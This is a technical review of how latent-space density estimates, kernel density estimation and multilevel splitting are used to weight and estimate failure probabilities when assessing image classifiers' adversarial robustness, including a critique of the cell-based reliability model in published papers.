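# Density estimation in learned latent spaces for assessing the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

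## Robustness, operational profiles, autoencoders and density estimates

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "7". Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when the picture changes slightly. To test robustness, an engineer picks some pictures and checks how the classifier labels slightly altered versions of each one, called its neighbourhood. The engineer must decide which pictures to pick and how much each result should count. One family of methods bases these decisions on a probability density. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A statistical method then estimates how dense the points are in each region. Neighbourhoods in denser regions get more weight because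 the classifier will presumably receive pictures like those more often.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the main method for assessing classifier robustness with density estimates in a latent space. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and tried it on robots. Both papers combine ideas from adversarial machine learning, software reliability engineering, generative modelling and classical statistics, and few readers will know all four.

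### Adversarial examples and two kinds of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close to a correctly labelled input and has the same true label. Often a person cannot see the difference between the two images. The distance between images is usually measured here as the largest change in any single pixel (the L∞ distance), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. All images within a radius ε of a central image make up its perturbation set, also called a norm ball. With ε = 0.1, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range.

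Most research on the subject concerns the worst point in such a set. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts that research by the question behind it: whether the set contains any adversarial example at all, how far the radius can grow before one appears, or which point in the set produces the largest prediction error. The answers all measure worst-case robustness. Probabilistic robustness is something else, namely the probability that a random point of the set gets the correct label:

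$$PR(x,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{x'}\,[\,f(x') = y\,]$$

Here f is the classifier, y is the true label of the image x, and x′ is a random point in the perturbation set around x. The local failure probability is one minus this number.

Suppose one point in a million in a perturbation set fools the classifier. The classifier is not robust on that set by the worst-case standard, but it is 99.9999% robust by the probabilistic standard, with a local failure probability of 0.000001.

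Which verdict matters depends a lot on who or what chooses the point. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, and ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can take at least 26 grey levels, so the set holds at least 10^1,109 different images. If one in a million of these is adversarial, there are still at least 10^1,103 adversarial examples, and an attacker who can follow the network's gradients has plenty to find. But a tester who draws 10,000 random points will see no failure about 99% of the time, which is why estimating such small probabilities takes special sampling methods.

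Zhao ties worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety in settings where nobody is trying to fool the system. Zhao argues that every practical application tolerates some risk, so it should be enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare, and that requiring no failures at all is usually unrealistic for a large network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly calls training against worst-case perturbations overly conservative and places probabilistic robustness between average accuracy and worst-case robustness. This reasoning seems right, but it assumes that disturbances occur at random.

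It also depends on the distribution from which random points are drawn. Zhao and colleagues draw uniformly from the perturbation set, as do Dong and colleagues. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian distribution around the image, which makes small changes more likely than large ones. With uniform sampling and 784 pixels, the chance that every pixel stays within 99% of its allowed change is 0.99^784, or about 0.0004. Nearly every draw therefore lies near the edge of the set, and the result describes how the classifier performs under something like heavy static. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution.

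Perfect worst-case robustness implies perfect probabilistic robustness, because if a set contains no adversarial example, the classifier labels every random draw from it correctly. The reverse is not true, as the one-in-a-million case shows.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, usually raised both worst-case and probabilistic robustness. In most cases it also achieved higher probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for that purpose. Those methods were more accurate on unperturbed images but less robust in the worst case. A good probabilistic robustness score is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do.

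### The operational profile

Measuring a classifier's robustness around one image doesn't show how often the classifier will receive similar images. Software engineers have long had the same problem with ordinary programs, where a bug in a frequently used function matters more than a bug in one that is rarely used. They address it with the operational profile, which John Musa set out in 1993. This is the probability distribution of the inputs that a program will receive in use. For an image classifier, it is a probability density over all possible images, written Op(x).

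Given a profile, reliability becomes a single number. Zhao and colleagues call it the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi, and define it as

$$\lambda = \int I\{x \text{ is misclassified}\}\; Op(x)\,dx$$

The function I equals 1 for an image that the classifier gets wrong and 0 for any other, so the integral, pmi, is the total probability of the images it misclassifies. This is the long-run share of errors on inputs drawn independently from the profile.

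The same classifier can have very different values of pmi depending on how it is used. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might err on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night-time images. In a delivery van that does 90% of its driving by day, pmi is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. In a taxi that drives equally by day and night, it is 0.055.

A classifier's test error is an estimate of pmi if the test images are a random sample from the profile. As Zhao and colleagues themselves note, k errors among n test images give the estimate k/n, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of pmi that makes the observed count most probable). This estimate requires no autoencoder or density, so a more elaborate method has to improve on a simple and sound baseline.

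Sample size is one area for improvement. If a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require about three million independent labelled images, all classified correctly.

Test sets also seldom resemble the data a classifier meets in use. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has exactly 6,000 in each of its ten classes, but a camera in use would probably not see the ten equally often. Zhao and colleagues note that people balance training data deliberately, because they want good performance on every class and may not know the future operational profile. Like Dong and colleagues, they nevertheless assume in their experiments that the available dataset represents the profile. Both groups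 acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice, and suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated images where it does.

Zhao and colleagues address sample size by getting more out of each labelled image. They describe their method as enlarging the test set with many new test cases around each original image, which they call a seed. But the new cases are unlabelled, and errors can't be counted without labels.

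### The true label, and how far it reaches

A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is useless, even though no perturbation ever changes its output. Both main papers use this example to explain why reliability requires robustness with respect to the true label rather than whatever label the classifier gives. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier "astute" if it gives the true label throughout a perturbation set. Zhao and colleagues turn astuteness into a probability and call the local failure probability "unastuteness".

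Published definitions of robustness differ on when a random point counts as a success. Zhao's guide requires the classifier to give it the same label as the central image, while Zhang and colleagues' benchmark requires the true label. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the central image correctly. If it gives the central image and every point around it the same wrong label, robustness is 100% under the first definition and zero under the second.

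Both main papers use r-separation, a property observed by Yang and colleagues, to determine the true label of an unlabelled neighbour. A dataset is r-separated if any two images with different true labels lie at least 2r apart. By the triangle inequality, perturbation sets of radius less than r around two such images cannot overlap, so no point can inherit conflicting labels.

Yang and colleagues measured the distances in four datasets by using an exact search to find each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. The last column of the table below shows the ratio of r, taken as half the training-set distance, to the attack radius that researchers usually use.

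| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Smallest distance, test image to training image | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a separation of 3 to 7 times the usual radius, though Restricted ImageNet is well above that range. They compare the full distance, 2r, with ε. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues mistakenly restate this as r being 3 to 7 times ε, which doubles the margin. The correct values of r/ε still exceed 1 in every row, so the argument still holds, but the margin for SVHN is much smaller than the restatement suggests.

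Yang and colleagues also had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 examples to get the figure of 0.094. The dataset contains a duplicate image with conflicting labels, which would make the smallest distance zero, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) later found that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are likewise typically some distance apart under several distance measures.

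This guarantees only that labels do not conflict. Dong and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every point within a set of radius less than r has the same true label as the seed, which calls for some caution.

The measured r is a minimum over a finite set of images, so adding images can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues say that they measured datasets and could not measure the underlying distribution. They expect images near the border between classes to be rare rather than absent.

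The distance also has little to do with how people see. On MNIST, a set around a 1 with a radius of nearly 0.369 (about half of 0.737) contains the same 1 with a horizontal stroke at 36% brightness across the top, which a reader might well call a 7. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which sets its test radius at r in the same way, acknowledges that the value comes from the dataset alone and is unrelated to which changes people can perceive.

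Separated classes do not necessarily form compact clusters. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes images that are far from every other class but closer to one of those classes than to the rest of their own. Within the radius r of such an image, its label still applies, but beyond r the nearest labelled neighbour is an unreliable guide to the correct label.

### Variational autoencoders

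The operational profile is a density over images, which have many pixels. The methods here reduce the number of dimensions with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The space of all codes is the latent space.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over possible codes instead of a single code.

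1. The encoder reads an image x and outputs d means μ and d spreads σ. Together they describe a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x).
2. The program draws d random numbers u from a standard normal distribution and forms a code z = μ + σu, coordinate by coordinate.
3. The decoder reads z and produces a reconstruction of the image.
4. The program scores the result and adjusts both networks to raise the score.

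The second step uses u because training requires calculating how a small change in μ or σ would change the score. This is easy when the randomness is drawn independently of μ and σ, which then enter by plain arithmetic.

The score for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - KL\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder, given a code from the cloud, assigns high probability to the original image. It measures reconstruction. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares the cloud for this image with a fixed prior distribution p(z), normally a standard normal in every coordinate. For Gaussian clouds it has a simple form:

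$$KL = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior exactly, so its KL penalty is zero. It also carries no information about the image, since every image could have the same μ and σ. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a KL penalty of about 3.8, but it gives the decoder fairly precise information about where this image lies along it.

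The two terms conflict because reconstruction improves when different images get narrow, widely separated distributions, while the divergence falls when all the distributions move close to the prior. Training produces a compromise in which similar images tend to get nearby codes and all the codes stay roughly within a few units of the origin. This is convenient for density estimation, but it also means that the arrangement of the codes reflects the training objective as well as the images. Anyone who needs a single point per image can use the mean μ.

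Both main papers compress images severely, using 8 dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, and 16 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image. For underwater images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, Dong and colleagues again used 8 dimensions, or one number for every 24,576 pixel values. They report that the reconstructions keep the essential features of the objects and blur the background. That loss is harmless if the background doesn't affect the classifier. It is more of a problem if murky water or an odd angle of light makes the classifier fail, because images with and without these conditions can end up with nearly the same code.

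Whether 8 or 16 numbers could be enough in principle depends on the images' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary. This is far lower than the number of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used distances between nearest neighbours to estimate an intrinsic dimension of between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values.

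Other methods give higher estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which used a diffusion model (a type of image generator), estimated MNIST's intrinsic dimension at about 97, with a standard deviation of 18. The estimate fell to about 30 for images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. Estimates that vary this much with resolution deserve some caution, and many of the 97 dimensions may reflect unimportant variations in pen strokes. Still, both estimates are well above 8, so a density over 8-number codes distinguishes only coarse types of digit and gives the same value to images that differ in finer ways.

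### Kernel density estimates

With the images reduced to codes, the remaining step is to turn a scatter of points into a density. The main papers use a kernel density estimate, or KDE, which involves no assumption that the density has any particular shape. It places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. For codes z₁ to zₙ in d dimensions, Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the formula

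$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{z - z_j}{h}\right)$$

K is the shape of the bump, typically a Gaussian, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. The estimate is high where many points lie close together, because their bumps overlap. The factor h^d keeps the total probability at 1. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues print 1/(nh) instead of 1/(nh^d), but 1/(nh) is correct only in one dimension. With a fixed h, this error multiplies every density by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ratio between two images' weights.

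The choice of K hardly matters, according to Chen, but the choice of h matters a great deal. If h is too small, the estimate is a row of spikes at the data points with almost nothing between them. If it is too large, separate clusters melt into one. Chen's formula for the average squared error shows the trade-off, with A and B standing for constants that depend on the true density and on the kernel:

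$$\text{error} \approx A\,h^4 + \frac{B}{n h^d}$$

The first term is the bias from smoothing, which grows with h. The second is the variance from having only n points, which shrinks as h grows, because each estimate then averages over more of them. The sum is smallest when the two terms are of similar size, and this happens when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). Putting that back into the formula gives an error proportional to

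$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

(Chen's tutorial prints the exponent as −2/(d+4), which is the rate for the error before squaring. The tutorial's own bias and variance terms give −4/(4+d), and so does the standard result in one dimension, n^(−4/5), which follows from the rate in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016) for a density with two derivatives.)

Density estimation is difficult in pixel space because the dimension d is in the denominator of the exponent. The table below evaluates the formulas for n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, leaving out all constants.

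| Dimensions d | Bandwidth n^(−1/(d+4)) | Error n^(−4/(4+d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 784 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A single data point would give an error of 1 on this scale, so in 784 dimensions, 60,000 images reduce the error by only about 5%. Matching the 0.026 error of the eight-dimensional case would take roughly 10^314 images. The bandwidth of 0.99 is also too large if the data have a spread of about 1 in each direction, as codes pulled towards a standard normal roughly do. Each bump is then as wide as the whole dataset, so the estimate can't resolve any structure inside it.

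These figures are useful only for comparison. The constants A and B also change with the dimension, and the formula assumes a smooth density that fills the space, which images in pixel space almost certainly do not have. A figure of 0.026 therefore doesn't mean that the density estimate is off by 2.6%. But the gap between 8 and 784 dimensions is too large for any plausible constants to close. Even in 16 dimensions, matching the eight-dimensional figure would take about 92 million images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.

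Dong and colleagues estimate the profile in a latent space because of this sparsity of data. They also argue that an image's label depends on its features rather than on individual pixels, so a density over features is closer to what an assessor wants. Compression helps only with estimating the density, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that because an adversarial example is a change to pixels, the robustness tests must still run in pixel space, where compression does not reduce the number of regions to test.

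## A two-dimensional classifier assessed cell by cell

When a classifier takes only two numbers as input, a tester can estimate the density directly and examine every region of the input space without an autoencoder. Zhao and colleagues introduced their reliability model on a problem of this kind, where it is easiest to see how the model's parts fit together and to check whether its result is right.

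### The Siemens problem

In 2021 Siemens set student teams a deliberately simple challenge. An assessor picks a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, called the operational profile, then draws points from that distribution. Points inside S are red and all others are green. A safety expert sees only the labelled points and must use them to train a classifier and give an upper bound on its pmi, the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

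Siemens suggested that a bound of 1 in 1,000 or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses would need a far lower bound. If the points stand for traffic lights, classifying a red point as green can cause an accident, while the opposite error only causes a delay. Zhao and colleagues count both kinds of error together. Their code repository, *ReAsDL*, classifies the points with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The reliability model only needs the classifier's outputs, so it would work the same way with a neural network.

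### From cells to one number

Cut the square into m cells that do not overlap. The pmi, λ, then splits into one term per cell:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the local failure probability in that cell. The equation is exact if λ_i is an average over inputs as they occur within the cell. The difficulty is estimating both numbers for each cell.

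Each cell should be small enough to have a single true label. Zhao and colleagues estimated the separation r as the smallest distance between differently labelled points, 0.004013, and chose cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each with an area of 0.000016. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate, so no cell contains known points with different labels.

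The weight Op_i comes from a kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps of width h = 0.2. The tester multiplies the density at the centre of the cell by the cell's area, so a density of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.000024. The tester estimates the uncertainty in the density with a bootstrap, which involves resampling the dataset with replacement many times, refitting the estimate each time and recording how much the density at the cell's centre varies.

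For λ_i, the tester draws n random points uniformly from the cell and counts the points, e_i in number, that the classifier labels differently from the cell's true label. The estimate, a_i, is the share of errors:

$$a_i = \frac{e_i}{n}$$

The variance of this estimate, s_i², is the sample variance of the individual results (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer) divided by n. If 30 of 1,000 points fail in a cell with a weight of 0.000024, the cell adds 0.03 × 0.000024 = 0.00000072 to the pmi.

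Let b_i be the estimated weight of cell i, and let t_i² be the variance of that estimate, which comes from the bootstrap. Adding up the cells gives a mean, a variance and an upper bound with confidence 1 − α:

$$\text{mean} = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

$$\text{variance} = \sum_i \Big(a_i^2 t_i^2 + s_i^2\,(b_i^2 + t_i^2)\Big)$$

$$\text{upper bound} = \text{mean} + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\text{variance}}$$

The last line treats the total as normally distributed, and z is 1.96 for a 97.5% bound.

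All this assumes that the estimates of every λ_i and every Op_i are independent. Within a cell, independence lets the tester multiply the two means. Between cells, it removes the covariance terms, so errors in the 62,500 estimates largely cancel out. Independence is hard to believe for the weights Op_i, because a kernel of width 0.2 spans 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get their densities from nearly the same data points and will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify in practice, but they keep it because it makes the mathematics tractable and because other reliability models that partition the input space also use it.

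### Where the labels come from

Counting failures requires a true label for each cell, and most cells don't have one. Zhao and colleagues handle this differently depending on what the cell contains.

A normal cell contains at least one labelled data point and takes that point's label. A cross-boundary cell contains points with different labels. Cells smaller than r should not contain such a mix, but r is only an estimate, so noisy labels or newly collected points can still produce a cross-boundary cell. The tester then sets that cell's failure probability to 1, the most pessimistic value.

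If a cell is empty of data points, the tester draws random points from it, runs the classifier on them, and takes the majority label as the true label. This assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, that means it is right on more than half of each cell, so the majority label is correct.

But suppose the classifier is wrong on more than half of an empty cell. The vote then picks the wrong label, and the tester counts the classifier's correct answers as its failures. If p is the true failure probability, the estimate comes out (apart from sampling noise) as

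$$\min(p,\;1-p)$$

A cell where the classifier is wrong 90% of the time gets an estimated error rate of 10%, and one where it is always wrong gets an estimate of zero. Mistakes in the vote can therefore only make the classifier look better than it is.

### Results on three datasets

Besides the Siemens example, Zhao and colleagues tested the model on two synthetic datasets of points in the unit square, a sparse one (DS-1) and a dense one (DS-2). For comparison they also report the average cell unastuteness, or ACU, which is the plain mean of the local failure probabilities:

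$$ACU = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i$$

The ACU equals the pmi when the profile is flat, since every cell then has the weight 1/m.

| Dataset | Estimated r | Cells | Training error | Test error | ACU | Estimated pmi | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.004013 | 250 × 250 | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| DS-1 (sparse) | 0.004392 | 250 × 250 | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
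| DS-2 (dense) | 0.002001 | 500 × 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

The weights have the intended effect. In the Siemens example, misclassifications tend to happen near the boundary between the colours. This boundary runs near the middle of the square, where the data are dense, so the weighting raises the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049. For DS-1, whose profile is fairly flat, the ACU and the pmi are nearly equal.

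The bounds are more troubling because all three lie below the test error, by a factor of nearly four for the Siemens example and nearly ten for DS-1. The test error should estimate the same pmi here, since the data are random draws from a fixed distribution.

Robustness does not explain why the ACU is lower than the test error, although Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues say it does. They argue that classifiers of two-dimensional points are much more robust than image classifiers, which makes the ACU lower than the test error, and that the model finds a middle point between the two that reflects the profile. But the true label decides what counts as a failure, so robustness around a misclassified point raises the pmi. If the λ_i and their weights were correct, the weighted sum would match the long-run test error, however robust the classifier was.

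### What could explain the gap

The published figures are enough to test several explanations, though neither paper carries out the checks that follow.

Chance is one possible explanation, since a small test set gives a noisy error rate. With 1,000 test points, a true pmi of 0.0049 would produce about five errors, and the probability of 18 or more would be below 1 in 100,000. For DS-1, chance would be implausible even with 100 test points, because the classifier would have made eight errors where the model predicts fewer than one. For DS-2, chance is a reasonable explanation unless the test set was large.

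The bounds may be too tight. The papers report a "variance" for each dataset, but these numbers fit the formula for the bound only if they are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Printed "variance" | Printed bound | Bound if this is a standard deviation | Bound if this is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| DS-1 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
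| DS-2 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

The small differences between the third and fourth columns are within rounding error. In the Siemens example, 0.000004 is also about the right size for a standard deviation, since sampling noise in the λ_i would contribute at most about 0.000007 with a flat profile and 1,000 draws per cell. If 0.000004 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002, which is hundreds of times larger.

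The stated uncertainty is tiny partly because the errors in different cells are assumed to be independent. But dropping that assumption would not close the gap. If the errors in all the cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would grow by at most a factor of the square root of the number of cells, which is 250 for the first two datasets and 500 for DS-2. The bounds would then rise to about 0.007, 0.015 and 0.007, which are all still below the test errors, so the mean itself must be too low.

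The weights could make the pmi somewhat too low. Bumps of width 0.2 near the edge of the square spill over it, and if the data were spread evenly, about 29% of the estimated probability would lie outside, where there are no cells. Unless the program rescales the weights, this lowers the pmi, but correcting for a loss of that size would raise the Siemens estimate to only about 0.007. DS-1 is stronger evidence that the main problem lies elsewhere. Its profile is fairly flat, so a test error of 8% means that the classifier gets roughly 8% of the square wrong, yet the cell estimates average 0.8%. No plausible weighting of a flat profile could account for a tenfold difference, which leaves the local failure probabilities as the main problem. The most likely reason they are too low is the vote in empty cells.

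The error rates fit this explanation. In the Siemens example, the forest misclassifies only 0.05% of its training points but 1.8% of test points, so nearly all of its errors occur away from the training data. If the labelled points that fill the normal cells are the training points, these errors mostly fall in empty cells. Many cells are probably empty, because 10,000 points spread evenly over 62,500 cells would leave about 85% of them empty.

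The cells are also so small that the classifier will usually give the same answer everywhere in an empty one, except in cells that its decision boundary crosses. When the answer is the same throughout, the vote is unanimous and the estimate is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. A straight boundary of length 1 crosses about 250 of the 62,500 cells, and on average the minority answer covers a quarter of each. That adds 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.001 to the ACU. A boundary of length 3 would produce the 0.003 that Zhao and colleagues report, even if the classifier never misclassified an input in use. In empty cells, the method therefore mostly measures the length of the decision boundary and gives hardly any information about whether the boundary is in the right place.

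Dong and colleagues defend the vote by arguing that a reasonably good classifier seldom errs in an empty cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the input space has "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random labelling. But the assumption concerns every cell, so good overall accuracy doesn't support it. A classifier that is 92% accurate can easily be completely wrong in 8% of cells this small. If the test error for DS-1 and the weights are roughly correct, cells with the wrong label must hold at least 7% of the profile.

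They also point out that most empty cells will stay empty, because few small regions of pixel space correspond to plausible images. This argument is reasonable for images but much weaker here, because new points can land almost anywhere that old ones did, and a density estimate with bumps 50 cells wide gives an empty cell nearly the same weight as the occupied cell beside it.

Dong and colleagues suggest finding a way to detect failure regions or paying people to label more cells. Human labels would fix the problem, but labelling random points from cells chosen in proportion to their weights is very close to collecting an ordinary test set, which needs no cells. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning reaches the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Counting test errors seems to be a counterexample, at least for this problem, because it requires only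 independent labelled draws from the profile. With this method, 18 errors in 1,000 would give a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.028, which is higher than 0.0049 but much more trustworthy.

### The separation distance shrinks as data arrive

The size of the cells depends on r, which can only stay the same or fall as the dataset grows. Dong and colleagues agree that r is hard to estimate. They propose monitoring it during operation and dividing the space into new cells when it changes significantly. They also believe that every real classification problem has some positive distance over which the true label is stable.

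The Siemens problem defines red as everything inside S and green as everything outside, so the two regions touch. The classes don't overlap, but there is a gap between them only if the hidden distribution leaves an empty strip along the border.

An estimate of 0.004 is weak evidence for such a strip. Suppose n points are spread evenly over the square and the two colours meet along a border of length L, with no gap. The expected number of differently coloured pairs closer than δ is then roughly n²Lδ³, so the closest such pair will be about (n²L)^(−1/3) apart. With L = 3, this distance falls to 0.004 at about 2,300 points. A tester who saw r = 0.004013 could not tell whether the classes were separated or the dataset was small.

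If there is no gap, recutting the square also leaves a larger share of the cells empty. Ten times as many points would shrink the closest distance by a factor of about 4.6, which would multiply the number of cells by about 21. The tester would then have to take more of the labels used to judge the classifier from the classifier itself.

Computing time also rises. At the reported 0.04 seconds per cell, the original 62,500 cells take about 40 minutes, and 21 times as many would take nearly 15 hours. A third input, with cells of the original width, would bring the total to 15.6 million cells, which would take about a week.

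## Estimating how often a classifier fails inside one perturbation set

In two dimensions, a tester could estimate a cell's failure probability by drawing points from the cell and counting the errors. For an image classifier, the tester has to estimate the failure probability within each perturbation set under test, regardless of the weight the set later receives. Counting errors still works in principle, but errors around a correctly classified image can be so rare that the tester never sees one.

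### The cost of plain sampling

Simple Monte Carlo estimates the failure probability p by counting errors among N random points. The estimate is unbiased, and its accuracy depends heavily on p, because N draws produce only pN errors on average. The number of pixels doesn't affect the accuracy.

Suppose p is one in a billion. A billion draws give a 63% chance of seeing at least one error, and three billion raise the chance to 95%. But a single error gives only a very rough estimate of p. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the estimate as (1 − p)/(pN), where N is the number of draws, so a standard error of 10% of p requires about 100/p draws, or 100 billion.

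In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour for five million draws around one image, using a network with two million parameters. At that speed, a billion draws would take 200 hours and 100 billion would take more than two years, all for one perturbation set. Newer hardware is much faster, but estimating the rate of failures that are ten times rarer still takes ten times as much work.

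### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Webb and colleagues adapted an older technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score that shows how close each point comes to fooling the classifier. A neural network computes a number z for every label and returns the label with the highest number, so a natural score for an image with true label y is

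$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x)$$

The score is negative when the true label wins and non-negative when another label ties with it or beats it. A point with a score of −8 is far from an error, while −0.2 is a near miss. The failure probability is the probability that s(x) ≥ 0. For any rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, it equals a product of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\,\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}]$$

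The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes, so that each factor is easy to estimate:

1. Draw N random points from the perturbation set and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that a fixed fraction ρ of the points reach, or at zero if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of points at or above the threshold, and discard the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N points again.
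5. Move every copy M times. Each move proposes a random nearby point and accepts it if it lies inside the perturbation set and still reaches the threshold. Otherwise the copy stays put.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new points, and stop once the threshold is zero.

The moves in step 5 are necessary because the copies start as duplicates, which carry no new information. The moves form a Markov chain, meaning each position depends only on the one before. The acceptance rule is this simple only for uniform noise, since other distributions also require comparing densities. Webb and colleagues adjust the length of the proposed steps so that the chains accept roughly 23% of them.

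Take N = 10,000, a kept fraction ρ of 0.1 and a picture of a 7 that the network labels confidently. With invented scores, a run might go like this:

| Round | Threshold | Points at or above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −4.7 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −3.4 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −2.3 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −1.3 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
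| 7 | 0 | 2,300 | 0.00000023 |

In the seventh round, more than a tenth of the points fool the classifier, so the threshold stops at zero and the last factor is 0.23. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.23, or 2.3 in ten million.

With 1,000 moves per point, each round takes ten million runs of the classifier, for a total of 70 million. Plain sampling would need about 430 million for a standard error of 10%, so the reduction here is modest, but it grows quickly as the probability falls. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds, or 90 million runs, against 100 billion for plain sampling. Going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ doubles the number of runs for splitting but multiplies it by a billion for plain sampling.

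If an image has no adversarial examples, the threshold will never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the run and report an estimate of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off. A positive estimate comes with actual misclassified points, so it proves that the classifier can fail in the set, but an estimate of zero doesn't rule out failures, since the algorithm may have missed them.

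### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried the estimator on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The dataset includes 500 properties for the network to satisfy, and formal verification had already shown that 172 have violations and the other 328 have none. With N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the estimator found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with roughly three seconds for splitting.

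Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Keeping a quarter or half of the points in each round biased the estimates for rarer events, even though a larger kept fraction reduces the variance in theory. This is probably because keeping a larger fraction requires more rounds, and the copies never become fully independent between rounds.

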